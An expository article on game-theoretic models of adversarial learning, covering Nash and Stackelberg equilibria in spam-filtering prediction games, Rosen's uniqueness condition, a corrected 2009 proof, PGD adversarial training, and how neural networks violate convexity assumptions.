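# Equilibrium concepts for prediction games with deep networks and non-convex losses

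## The game between a learner and an adversary who changes the data

A prediction game models machine learning under attack as a game between a learner, who picks a predictive model, and an adversary, who picks a change to the data the model will be used on. Most learning algorithms rest on the assumption that this data will be of the same kind as the training data. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) point out in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* that the assumption can fail when the data come from somebody whose interests conflict with the learner's. For example, spammers design their message templates to get a low score from popular filters, and credit card thieves adjust how much they charge, and at what kinds of business, to avoid setting off an alarm.

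Game theory's usual solution to a game is an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own. For simple models, theorems guarantee exactly one equilibrium if the players' loss functions are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). The loss functions of deep neural networks are not convex, so researchers have proposed several weaker concepts to use instead.

### What each player chooses and pays

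Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave an early formal version of the game, with spam as the test case. Spammers fooled filters by inserting harmless words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation, and when filters were updated to catch these tricks, spammers found new ones. In the model, the sender gains when spam passes for innocent mail and loses something for every feature of the message that changes. If the filter adds up evidence feature by feature, the sender's best plan is to find the set of changes that brings the total under the filter's threshold with the smallest loss, and to make them only if that loss is less than the value of delivery. Suppose delivery is worth 10 units and the sender loses 2 for each word swapped. The sender will make four swaps to get a message through, but if the message needs five, the sender leaves it unchanged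 and the filter catches it.

Brückner and his co-authors state the game more generally. The learner chooses the parameters w of a model. The adversary, a single player who stands for all senders of mail, chooses an action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the change to message i, so that xᵢ becomes xᵢ + aᵢ. The true label yᵢ (spam or not) stays as it was. Each player has a cost to keep low:

J(w,a) = Σᵢ cᵢ · ℓ(w, xᵢ + aᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ · R(w)  (learner)

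K(w,a) = Σᵢ dᵢ · m(w, xᵢ + aᵢ, yᵢ) + σ · T(a)  (adversary)

Here ℓ and m are the two players' losses on a message, and the weights cᵢ and dᵢ express how much that message matters to each player. For example, an email provider may care far more about a lost business letter than about one more piece of spam. R(w) is a regularizer that penalizes complicated models, T(a) penalizes the adversary for altering the data, and the positive numbers ρ and σ weight the two penalties. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, define T(a) as half the average squared distance between the original and altered messages. Both players' costs use the training sample, altered as the adversary would alter it, as a stand-in for future mail.

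The model is still in use. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, study a version with squared losses, in which the adversary moves each input to a new position x̂ that minimizes

(w·x̂ − z)² + γ‖x̂ − x‖²,

where z is the score the adversary would like the model to give and γ is the price of moving the data. One message with one feature is enough to see how this works. Let the feature be x = 4, the correct score 4, the sender's desired score z = 0, and γ = 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives the sender's reply, x̂ = 4/(1 + w²). If the learner uses the weight w = 1, the sender cuts the feature from 4 to 2 and the message scores 2. If the learner doubles the weight to get a higher score, the sender cuts the feature to 0.8 and the score falls to 1.6. A learner who ignores the reply can make things worse by trying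 harder.

### Opposed and merely conflicting aims

A game is zero-sum when one player's loss is exactly the other's gain. The learner then tries to minimize a single function f(w,a) that the adversary tries to maximize. The one-message game above is not zero-sum, because moving the feature adds to the sender's loss without reducing the learner's. Most real cases are not zero-sum either. A phisher, for example, wants to profit from stolen account details, not to maximize the email provider's error rate. Brückner and colleagues therefore regard the zero-sum assumption as often too pessimistic, and a learner who prepares for the worst possible sender may do badly against the actual one.

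The assumption still has practical advantages. The learner does not have to guess the adversary's cost function, and any guarantee obtained under the assumption covers every adversary who can make the same changes. Zero-sum models usually replace the penalty T(a) with a hard limit, so the adversary can make any change within an allowed set without penalty but cannot go outside it.

### Best responses and equilibria

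A best response is an action that is optimal for one player given the other player's action. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions (w\*, a\*), each a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by deviating alone. For a zero-sum game this means

f(w\*, a) ≤ f(w\*, a\*) ≤ f(w, a\*) for every w and every a.

The definition suits players who each move without knowing the other's choice. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the learner commits first, and the adversary sees the model and responds optimally. The learner anticipates this response and chooses the w that minimizes its own loss after the adversary has responded. If the adversary has several equally good responses, Brückner and Scheffer have the learner assume the one that gives the learner the highest loss.

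These two concepts can give very different answers. In the one-message game, the Stackelberg equilibrium is at w = 1, where the score after the sender's reply, 4w/(1 + w²), peaks at 2 and the learner's squared error is 4. The game has no Nash equilibrium. If the sender chooses x̂ = 2, the learner's best response is w = 2, which restores the score to 4. The sender then prefers x̂ = 0.8, to which the learner's best response is w = 5, and the next round raises the weight to 26. A penalty R(w) on large weights would keep them from growing without limit.

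The right equilibrium concept depends on what the adversary knows. Brückner and Scheffer list three conditions under which a learner can safely play its part of a Nash equilibrium: the adversary is rational, it has no information about the model before it acts, and only one equilibrium exists. If there are several equilibria, the two players may choose actions from different ones, and the resulting pair of actions can be arbitrarily bad for both. Brückner and colleagues prove uniqueness under convexity conditions on the costs. A spammer who can probe the filter violates the information condition, so the Stackelberg model fits better. That model is somewhat too pessimistic, because it assumes the spammer knows the filter, and email providers do not publish full descriptions of their filters.

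### Why the order of moves can matter

In a zero-sum game, a learner who moves first should look at the robust loss

φ(w) = max over a of f(w,a),

the loss of model w under the worst change the adversary is allowed. A Stackelberg equilibrium is then a minimizer w of φ together with a maximizing a. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, call such a pair a global minimax point.

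Suppose a provider can run one of two filters, one based on words and the other on links, and a spammer has time for only one of two disguises. Each entry below is an invented figure for the percentage of spam that gets through.

| | Sender disguises words | Sender hides links |
|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 60 | 10 |
| Link filter | 20 | 50 |

If the provider moves first, the word filter has a robust loss of 60 and the link filter has one of 50, so the provider picks the link filter and lets 50% through. If the sender moves first, the provider answers disguised words with the link filter (20) and hidden links with the word filter (10), so the sender disguises words and 20% gets through. The duality gap, the difference between the game's value when the learner moves first and its value when the adversary does, is 30 points. No cell of the table is a Nash equilibrium, because in each one a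 player would do better by switching.

Moving second never hurts. For any particular w′ and a′,

min over w of f(w,a′) ≤ f(w′,a′) ≤ max over a of f(w′,a).

The left side does not depend on w′ and the right side does not depend on a′, so the inequality still holds when the adversary picks the best a′ and the learner picks the best w′. This gives the minimax inequality: max over a of min over w of f(w,a) is at most min over w of max over a of f(w,a). The gap is therefore zero or positive, and it is zero when a Nash equilibrium exists. If the 50 in the table were 15, the link filter and disguised words would form a Nash equilibrium, with a value of 20 whoever moves first.

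So far each player has used a pure strategy, which is a single action. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. Suppose that in the original table the provider runs the word filter with probability 3/8 and the link filter with probability 5/8. Then 35% of the spam gets through on average, whichever disguise the sender picks. If the sender chooses each disguise with probability 1/2, the average is also 35% against either filter. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so the two distributions form a mixed Nash equilibrium, and the gap has closed. Knowing the provider's probabilities doesn't help the sender, but a sender who finds out which filter is running today is playing the game with pure strategies again.

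### Convex and concave functions

A few definitions make it possible to say when the gap closes without randomization.

- A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph, as with w².
- A function is concave if its negative is convex.
- A function g is strongly convex if g(w) − μ‖w‖² is still convex for some μ > 0, which rules out flat stretches and leaves room for only one minimum.
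- A set in a finite-dimensional space is compact if it is bounded and contains its own boundary, and convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points.

Under Maurice Sion's 1958 theorem, the order of moves makes no difference when f is continuous, convex in w and concave in a, and the players choose from compact convex sets. The game in the table doesn't meet the last condition, because the sets aren't convex: there is no option halfway between the word filter and the link filter. Mixing adds the points in between. The average loss is linear in each player's probabilities, and therefore both convex and concave in them, so the theorem applies.

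### Adversarial training

Adversarial training applies the zero-sum game with the learner moving first to neural networks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it up for image classifiers. The parameters w are now the weights of a network, and L(w, x, y) is its loss on an image x with label y. The adversary may add to each image a perturbation from a set S, in their experiments any perturbation that changes no pixel by more than a fixed amount ε. On a training sample,

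f(w,a) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(w, xᵢ + aᵢ, yᵢ), with every aᵢ in S.

Each aᵢ affects only its own term, so the adversary can attack the images one at a time, and φ(w) is the average of the n worst-case losses. Training alternates between searching for perturbations that raise the loss and updating the weights.

For the inner search Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The descent is on the negative of the loss, so the attack climbs the loss itself.) It starts from a random perturbation in S and repeats the step

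a ← Π( a + α · sign(∇ₐ L(w, x + a, y)) ).

The sign of the gradient ∇ₐL at each pixel shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the loss. Each step moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the same amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any pixel outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack took 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. A pixel that was 0.5 in the original image may range from 0.2 to 0.8, so if a step takes it from 0.795 to 0.805, the projection puts it back at 0.8. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, the attack took 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

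The outer update is ordinary network training on the altered images. The procedure holds the perturbations fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to w, and moves the weights a small step against it. It then attacks the next batch of images using the new weights. One PGD run per image is enough for each pass through the data, because the image gets a new random starting point on the next pass.

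*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme outside image recognition, to harden detectors of Android malware. The permitted changes differ for each program, and an altered program must still do its malicious work. Many detectors describe an app by a list of yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests. An attacker can usually turn a "no" into a "yes" by adding code from a harmless app, but turning a "yes" into a "no" may mean removing something the malware needs.

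### What to call a solution

For a neural network, f is typically nonconvex-nonconcave (neither convex in w nor concave in a), so Sion's theorem doesn't apply. Jin and colleagues give a simple example of the problem, f(w,a) = sin(w + a). If the adversary moves second, it can always make the sine 1, and if the learner moves second, it can always make the sine −1. The gap is 2, so there is no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. A Stackelberg equilibrium does exist, as it must for any continuous f on compact sets, but φ(w) = 1 for every w, so every model qualifies and the concept doesn't help the learner choose one.

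Even when the Stackelberg equilibrium singles out one good model, finding it is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect none. Practitioners instead use adversarial training, which takes small steps in w and in a, each guided by the slope of the loss at the current point. They stop after some number of passes and deploy the network. Neither player can rule out that a distant alternative would have served it better, so it is unclear in what sense the final pair of w and a is a solution of the game.

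## When a unique equilibrium is guaranteed: convex losses and strong regularizers

When the learner and the sender move simultaneously, playing a Nash equilibrium makes sense for the learner only if there is exactly one. Brückner and colleagues proved in 2012 that a unique equilibrium exists if the losses are convex, the penalties on complicated models and on altered messages are strong enough, and the two players' losses curve in the same way. Their theorem replaced a 2009 theorem whose proof contained an error.

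### The trouble with several equilibria

Even a game about a single spam message can have three equilibria. Suppose the message has one feature, with the value 3. The learner picks a weight w, the sender changes the feature to x̂, and the message scores wx̂. The learner wants a score of at least 1, and the sender wants a low one. Their costs are

J = 2 · max(0, 1 − wx̂) + ½w²  (learner)

K = wx̂ + ¼(x̂ − 3)²  (sender)

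The sender's best response is x̂ = 3 − 2w. The learner's best response to a positive x̂ is the smaller of 1/x̂ and 2x̂. Three pairs (w, x̂) satisfy both conditions.

| Weight w | Feature x̂ | Score | Learner's cost | Sender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 2.16 |

Both players do best with w = 0.5 and x̂ = 2, but they can't agree on it in advance. If the learner plays w = 0.5 and the sender plays x̂ = 0.6, the score is only 0.3 and the learner's loss is 1.525, higher than at any equilibrium. If the learner plays w = 1.2 and the sender plays x̂ = 2, the sender's loss is 2.65, also higher than at any equilibrium. An algorithm that searches for an equilibrium may also return a different model depending on where it starts.

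### Conditions for at least one equilibrium

The theorem covers models that score a message by a weighted sum of its features, w·x̂ᵢ, where x̂ᵢ = xᵢ + aᵢ is the altered message. The features may be complicated functions of the raw text, but they must be fixed before training, and the sender alters them directly. The proof depends on this linearity, which is part of the model's definition and not one of the numbered assumptions. Because the score is linear, a loss that is convex in the score is also convex in w for a fixed message and in the message for a fixed w. A neural network that learns its own features does not have a linear score of this kind.

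Brückner and colleagues need three conditions for an equilibrium to exist:

- Both losses, ℓ and m, are convex in the score and twice continuously differentiable, which means that their curvature is defined everywhere and never jumps.
- Both regularizers, R and T, are strongly convex and twice continuously differentiable.
- Both players choose from nonempty, compact, convex sets.

Adding a strongly convex penalty to a convex loss makes each player's cost strongly convex, so each player has at most one best response to any action of the other. Compact action sets ensure that this best response exists and, together with continuous costs, that it varies continuously with the other player's action.

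Brückner's doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games* (2012), illustrates why an equilibrium exists when each action is a single number. In a box with one player's action on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis, one player's best responses form an unbroken curve from bottom to top, and the other's form an unbroken curve from left to right. The curves must cross, and any crossing is a Nash equilibrium. With more dimensions, existence follows from a fixed-point theorem.

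The earlier one-message game with squared losses had no equilibrium because the learner kept raising the weight. Capping the weight at 10 creates an equilibrium at w = 10, where the sender cuts the feature from 4 to about 0.04. An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome for the learner, whose squared error here is about 13, compared with 4 at the Stackelberg equilibrium.

Most of these conditions are easy to meet with a linear model. Standard regularizers such as ½‖w‖² qualify. The hinge loss of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, has a corner, so Brückner and colleagues replace it with a smoothed version. They make the action sets compact by confining both players to balls of any finite radius. Requiring the action sets to be convex is more restrictive, because a yes-or-no feature has no values in between.

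### Rosen's condition for uniqueness

The tool for ruling out a second equilibrium comes from Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. Take the gradient of each player's cost with respect to that player's own action, multiply it by a positive weight, and stack the results:

g(w,a) = ( r₀ ∇_w J(w,a), r₁ ∇ₐ K(w,a) ).

This is the pseudo-gradient. (It is "pseudo" because it is usually not the gradient of any single function.) The game has at most one equilibrium if g is strictly monotone, which means that

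(g(u) − g(v)) · (u − v) > 0

for any two different pairs of actions u and v. To see why, suppose u and v were both equilibria. At u, neither player can lower its cost by moving towards its action in v, so g(u)·(v − u) ≥ 0. By the same reasoning at v, g(v)·(u − v) ≥ 0. Adding these gives (g(u) − g(v))·(u − v) ≤ 0, which contradicts strict monotonicity.

The usual way to check monotonicity is to differentiate g once more, which gives a matrix G called the pseudo-Jacobian. Its diagonal blocks measure the curvature of each player's cost in that player's own action, and its off-diagonal blocks measure how much the slope in that action changes with the other player's action. If G is positive definite everywhere, meaning that s·Gs > 0 for every nonzero vector s, then g is strictly monotone.

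Rosen's condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) extends it to give another sufficient condition for some games of this kind.

### Conditions for at most one equilibrium

Brückner and colleagues apply Rosen's result by imagining a separate sender for each message. This leaves the equilibria unchanged, but it allows a separate weight for each message in the pseudo-gradient. The learner gets the weight 1 and the sender of message i gets cᵢ/dᵢ, the ratio of the message's importance to the two players. G is then positive definite under three further conditions:

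- **Equal curvature.** The second derivatives of the losses agree, ℓ″ = m″, at every score and for both labels.
- **Enough regularization.** The strengths of the two penalties satisfy ρσ > τ² · (Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ) / (λ_R λ_T). Here λ_R and λ_T are the smallest curvatures of R and T in any direction, and τ is the largest possible value of ½|ℓ′ + m′|, half the sum of the two losses' slopes.
- **Compatible costs.** Either each message matters equally to both players (cᵢ = dᵢ), or the marginal penalty for altering one message doesn't depend on the changes to the others.

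The proof splits G into three matrices and shows that none of them can make s·Gs negative and that one always makes it positive.

The equal-curvature condition takes care of the matrix that contains the second derivatives of the losses. Let p be the change in a message's score caused by a small move of the learner, and q the change caused by a small move of the sender. The message then contributes

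cᵢ (p + q)(ℓ″p + m″q)

to s·Gs. If ℓ″ = m″, this is cᵢℓ″(p + q)², which convexity keeps from being negative. If ℓ″ = 1 and m″ = 0, however, the choice p = 1 and q = −2 gives −cᵢ.

This is what happens in the game with three equilibria. The sender's loss there is linear, so it has no curvature, while the learner's loss has all its curvature at the corner where the score is 1. The corner breaks the smoothness condition, but rounding it off slightly still leaves three equilibria. The regularization is strong enough, since ρσ = 1 · ½ = ½ exceeds the bound of ¼. After rounding, equal curvature is the only condition that fails, so the theorem would be false without it. Brückner and colleagues call it a crucial restriction.

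The regularization bound comes from the matrix that contains the slopes of the losses. A symmetric two-by-two matrix with diagonal entries A and C and off-diagonal entry B is positive definite when A and C are positive and AC > B². Here ρλ_R and σλ_T correspond to A and C, and B² is at most τ²Σᵢcᵢdᵢ.

Opposed interests make uniqueness easier to guarantee because τ depends on the sum of the slopes, which partly cancel when one loss rises with the score while the other falls. Shared interests can produce several equilibria. Suppose a newsletter publisher can add a mark a between −1 and 1, the provider reads it with a weight w between −1 and 1, and both want the product wa to be high. The provider's cost is −wa + ½ρw² and the publisher's is −wa + ½σa². With ρ = σ = ½, there are equilibria at (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 0). Here τ = 1, so the theorem applies once ρσ > 1. With ρ = σ = 2, only (0,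 0) remains.

The last matrix contains the regularizers' curvature that the bound has not already used. Multiplying its rows by different weights cᵢ/dᵢ could stop it from being positive semidefinite, and the compatible-costs condition prevents that.

### The error in the 2009 proof

In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), Brückner and Scheffer originally claimed a unique equilibrium under much weaker conditions. The regularizers had to be strictly convex, and the losses had to be convex, twice differentiable and monotonic in opposite directions, but the theorem did not require equal curvature or a minimum amount of regularization.

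In their proof, they wrote the pseudo-Jacobian as a sum of two matrices and concluded from the eigenvalues of each that the sum was positive definite. Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at the University of Würzburg, noticed that this doesn't follow. The step is valid for symmetric matrices, but the pseudo-Jacobian is generally not symmetric.

The matrix G with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) isn't positive definite, even though both its eigenvalues are 1, because s = (1, −1) gives s·Gs = −2. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (4, 1) also has both eigenvalues equal to 1. But the sum of the two matrices has rows (2, 4) and (4, 2), and one of its eigenvalues is −2.

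In the thesis, Brückner thanks Kanzow for pointing out the problem and helping to develop a revised version, and Kanzow became a co-author of the 2012 paper. The new proof adds the slope matrix to its transpose and computes the eigenvalues of the resulting symmetric matrix. The regularization bound makes them all positive.

The old claim is false, though the 2012 paper treats it as unproven. The game with three equilibria is a counterexample once its corner is rounded off. The learner's loss falls with the score and the sender's loss rises with it. Both losses are convex, and both penalties are strictly convex.

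### How much regularization is enough

The Nash model in the 2009 experiments used a pair of losses that does have equal curvature, the logistic loss and its mirror image:

ℓ = log(1 + e^(−yz)), m = log(1 + e^(yz)),

where z is the score and y is 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. For a spam message the slopes are −1/(1 + e^z) and e^z/(1 + e^z), and their sum is

(e^z − 1)/(e^z + 1),

which always lies strictly between −1 and 1. For legitimate mail the two slopes trade places, so the sum is the same. Since compact action sets keep the scores finite, τ is below ½.

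Let every message have the weight 1/n for both players, so that Σᵢcᵢdᵢ = 1/n, and let the regularizers be ½‖w‖² and ½‖a‖², which both have curvature 1. The equilibrium is then unique if

ρσ ≥ 1/(4n).

For n = 1000 this is 0.00025, which two strengths of 0.016 would satisfy.

How little regularization this seems to require depends on how one measures the sender's penalty. The regularizer ½‖a‖² sums the squared changes to all messages. Brückner and colleagues average them instead, which reduces the curvature of T to 1/n and makes the bound ρσ ≥ ¼ for any number of messages.

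With the averaged penalty, the sender's best response moves each message by less than ‖w‖/σ, which is at most 4ρ‖w‖ under the bound. If the learner regularizes lightly, with ρ = 0.01, a unique equilibrium is therefore guaranteed only when the sender moves each message by less than 4% of the length of w. To keep the guarantee when the sender makes larger changes, the learner has to regularize more.

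Nash logistic regression, the version that Brückner and colleagues tested in 2012, needs four times as much regularization, ρσ ≥ 1. The sender's loss is log(1 + e^z) for every message, because honest senders also want their mail delivered. The two players therefore have the same loss on legitimate mail, where the slopes of their losses can add up to almost 2, so τ can be close to 1.

A positive definite pseudo-Jacobian also helps an algorithm find the equilibrium. Exploitability, the total amount the players could gain by switching to best responses, is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Under the theorem's conditions, a weighted version of this total falls when both players move a suitable part of the way towards their best responses, so the algorithm can repeat such steps until it reaches the equilibrium.

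Brückner and colleagues ran this method and a gradient-based one on samples of 400 real emails, starting from different random points. When the regularization met the bound, the runs always reached the same equilibrium. They still did when ρσ was four times smaller than the bound requires, so the bound is conservative. When ρσ was sixteen times too small, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

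In practice the learner also has to know σ, which belongs to the sender. The researchers tried to estimate σ from the most recent emails available before testing, but changing it barely affected accuracy on those emails. They concluded that σ is hard to estimate without labelled future emails or other knowledge of the sender. For Nash logistic regression they fixed σ at 8, which makes the bound ρ ≥ 1/8.

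They measured accuracy with the F-measure, which balances missed spam against blocked legitimate mail and is at best 1. On mail from an email provider, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.957 when the sender changed nothing and 0.912 when a simulated sender played its part of the equilibrium. The Nash version scored 0.924 and 0.925 in the same two cases, trading some accuracy against a passive sender for more against an active one. The simulated sender behaved exactly as the theory assumes, so a more demanding test used real mail that arrived after the training period. Across four email collections, the Nash version was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 comparisons and significantly worse in 5.

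### When the learner moves first

The Stackelberg version suits a filter that a security company releases at intervals, since spammers can study each release before they respond. Brückner and Scheffer, in their 2011 paper, need fewer conditions for this game. The sender's loss must be convex and continuously differentiable in the score, the penalty T must be half the average squared distance, and every point in the feature space must correspond to some message the sender could write. The sender's cost is then strictly convex, so there is exactly one best response in terms of features:

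x̂ᵢ = xᵢ + tᵢw, with tᵢ = −(n/σ) · dᵢ · m′(w·x̂ᵢ, yᵢ).

The sender moves every message along the direction of w, and only the distance tᵢ varies. If the sender's loss is the score and all messages have equal weight, every tᵢ is −1/σ and every score falls by ‖w‖²/σ. The learner can allow for this by requiring a larger margin for spam than for legitimate mail.

This setting requires neither the equal-curvature condition nor a lower bound on ρσ, because it doesn't matter if there are several equilibria. The sender responds to the model it sees, so it doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the learner will choose. If several models are optimal for the learner, it can pick any of them.

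The drawback is that the learner's problem is generally not convex. Brückner and Scheffer use a standard solver that finds a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but may be only locally optimal. Wei and colleagues' algorithm finds the global optimum for squared losses.

Neither the 2011 theorem nor the 2012 one covers a sender whose loss is exactly the learner's with the sign reversed, m = −ℓ, as in adversarial training. The two losses can both be convex only if they are straight lines. The mirrored logistic loss stays convex because it reverses the sign of the score rather than the loss. Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 paper treats the m = −ℓ case separately and shows that if the game has a unique Nash equilibrium, it solves a minimax problem whose objective is the learner's loss plus the learner's penalty minus the sender's. But the paper can't guarantee that a unique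 equilibrium exists, even for a linear model, because the sender's cost may no longer be convex.

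## Which of these assumptions a neural network breaks

The 2012 theorem requires a score that is linear in the weights, smooth convex losses, strongly convex regularizers and compact convex action sets. Even a network with one or two weights can violate these conditions. But a network's loss is still continuous, so if the weights are also bounded, a zero-sum game has a Stackelberg equilibrium.

### Convexity in the weights

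The smallest network with two layers multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂. If the input is 1 and the correct output is 1, the squared loss is

(w₁w₂ − 1)².

The squared loss is 0 at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), but 1 at their midpoint (0, 0), so it isn't convex in the weights. It is convex in the network's output, so the non-convexity comes from multiplying one weight by another.

A strong regularizer doesn't help much. Suppose the learner adds the penalty λ(w₁² + w₂²). Along the line w₁ = w₂ = t, the total cost is

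(t² − 1)² + 2λt² = 1 + 2(λ − 1)t² + t⁴,

which curves downward at the origin unless λ is at least 1. But the penalty also shrinks the output. The cheapest way to produce a positive output p is with two equal weights, at a penalty of 2λp, so the learner minimizes (p − 1)² + 2λp. The best output is 1 − λ. With λ = 0.1 the network outputs 0.9, and once λ reaches 1 it outputs zero.

The penalty has to be larger further from the origin. If both weights can lie anywhere between −E and E, the cost is convex only when λ is at least 1 + E². Any penalty that makes the game convex on such a square therefore makes the network useless.

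### Convexity on the adversary's side

Most modern networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Two of them can compute a distance:

max(0, x − w) + max(0, w − x) = |x − w|.

Let the original input be 0. The adversary can move it to any a between −1 and 1, and the learner chooses w from the same range. The learner tries to minimize the output f(w,a) = |a − w|, and the adversary tries to maximize it. The function f is convex in w but not concave in a, so only the adversary's half of the convexity condition fails.

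That removes every Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because the learner always wants to match a and the adversary always wants to move away. The adversary's best response is −1 when w is positive and 1 when w is negative. At w = 0 both are best responses, and every action between them is worse. The existence proof needs the best responses to form an unbroken curve, but here they jump from one end of the range to the other.

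Brückner and colleagues keep the sender's cost convex by letting the sender choose the features directly, but the action set may then not be convex. Suppose a message x between −1 and 1 has the features (x, x²). The possible features form a piece of a parabola, which contains (−1, 1) and (1, 1) but not the point halfway between them, (0, 1), because x = 0 gives (0, 0).

The same problem arises with yes-or-no features. Brückner and colleagues suggest enlarging the action set, which makes the learner prepare for some messages that nobody could write. They expect the resulting filter to be more defensive than the best one but less defensive than a worst-case filter.

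The theorem assumes that each player's action set does not depend on what the other player does. A neural network breaks this assumption because the learner also trains the last hidden layer, which supplies the features, so the set of features the adversary can reach changes with w.

### Bounded weights

Limits on pixel changes make the adversary's action set compact, but a network's weights have no similar limits. Suppose the training sample is one spam message whose only feature equals 1, so its score is the weight w and its logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−w)). The loss is 0.31 at w = 1, 0.007 at w = 5 and 0.00005 at w = 10. It keeps falling toward 0 as w grows but never reaches it, so no weight is optimal.

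The logistic loss still has no minimizer under attack. If the adversary can move the feature by up to 0.3, the worst score for a positive w is 0.7w, and the robust loss is φ(w) = log(1 + e^(−0.7w)). This loss keeps falling as w grows, so the game has no Stackelberg equilibrium. The same is true for any network that can classify all its training examples correctly under attack by a clear margin, because the learner can always lower the logistic loss by scaling up the last layer.

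If the learner keeps w between −E and E, a minimizer exists at w = E, but it depends on a bound the learner chose arbitrarily. A penalty such as ½ρw² also creates a minimizer, because as w grows, the penalty eventually outweighs any further reduction in the loss.

### Duplicate solutions and corners

In a network with one hidden layer, swapping two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights changes w but not the output. Ten different hidden units can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, each giving a different w with the same output. Standard regularizers penalize them all equally, so if one is part of an equilibrium, they all are.

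If the cost were strictly convex in the network's weights, it could have only one minimizer. Exchanging hidden units doesn't change the cost, so this minimizer would have to stay the same after any exchange, which means all the hidden units would be identical. The network could then do no more than a network with a single hidden unit.

These duplicates do no harm, because the adversary faces the same function whichever version the learner picks. In a zero-sum game, even Nash equilibria with different functions are interchangeable. If (w, a) and (w′, a′) are both equilibria, then

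f(w,a) ≤ f(w′,a) ≤ f(w′,a′) ≤ f(w,a′) ≤ f(w,a).

Each step in the chain holds because a player can't gain by leaving an equilibrium. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its values are equal, and players who choose strategies from different equilibria lose nothing. In the game with three equilibria, players could lose by doing this because that game was not zero-sum.

ReLUs also break the smoothness condition. If a message's score is max(0, w), its logistic loss is flat for negative w and has a slope of about −½ just above zero. The loss has no second derivative at the corner, so the pseudo-Jacobian doesn't exist there. A smooth activation function removes the corner, but the loss still isn't convex, because its slope has to fall from 0 to a negative value and the slope of a convex function never falls. The two-weight network above is another example of a loss that has no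 corners but isn't convex.

### Existence without convexity

The existence result of Jin and colleagues for a continuous f and compact action sets doesn't depend on convexity. On compact sets, a small enough change in w changes f(w,a) by at most a small δ for every a at once. The maximum over a, φ(w), then also changes by at most δ, so φ is continuous and has a minimum on the learner's compact action set. In the game |a − w|, the robust loss is φ(w) = 1 + |w|, so the learner chooses w = 0 and the adversary answers with 1 or −1.

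In *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) apply this reasoning to ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers and units. They prove that an equilibrium exists if every weight lies between −E and E, whether the loss is averaged over a data distribution or a training sample. They treat the bound as if it did not limit the result's generality, and conclude that the equilibrium solves the training problem over all possible weights. But the one-message example shows that this problem may have no solution.

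Gao and his co-authors also claim that the equilibrium network has the highest possible accuracy under attack if the game uses the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner. This loss is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct label, so it is negative when the network is right. The last step of their proof assumes that a network that minimizes the average margin loss also minimizes the number of errors, which doesn't follow.

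A spam filter without hidden layers is a counterexample. Let the score be wx + b, with w and b between −1 and 1, and let a positive score mean spam. The sample has two spam messages at x = 0.9 and a legitimate one at x = 0.5, and the adversary can move each message by 0.1.

| Filter | Score of each spam message | Score of the legitimate message | Average loss under attack | Correct under attack |
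|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1, b = 1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | −0.67 | 2 of 3 |
| w = 1, b = −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.10 | 3 of 3 |

The first filter is the Stackelberg equilibrium. It labels all three messages as spam, and its large margins on the two spam messages outweigh its error on the third. The existence theorem still holds, but an equilibrium can be a poor filter when the loss lets large margins offset errors.

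Many networks that behave differently also have nearly the same accuracy under attack. Gao and colleagues trained two small image classifiers on CIFAR10 with the margin loss, then retrained them on unaltered images while allowing the weights to change by at most 3%. The larger network's accuracy under attack stayed at about 40.1%, but its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 72.2% to 75.4%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, instead let the adversary choose a whole data distribution within a certain distance of the training sample. They prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists when the set of weights is compact. The loss can be discontinuous, as long as any jumps go in a direction that preserves the learner's minimum and the adversary's maximum.

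Liu and colleagues also require the loss to be convex in the weights for the order of moves to make no difference. They don't require concavity in the data, because the adversary picks a distribution, as in a mixed strategy. In the game |a − w|, an adversary who puts half the probability on −1 and half on 1 causes an average loss of 1 whatever w the learner chooses. The learner can guarantee an average loss of at most 1 by choosing w = 0, so the order of moves no longer matters. The two-weight network's loss is still not convex in the weights.

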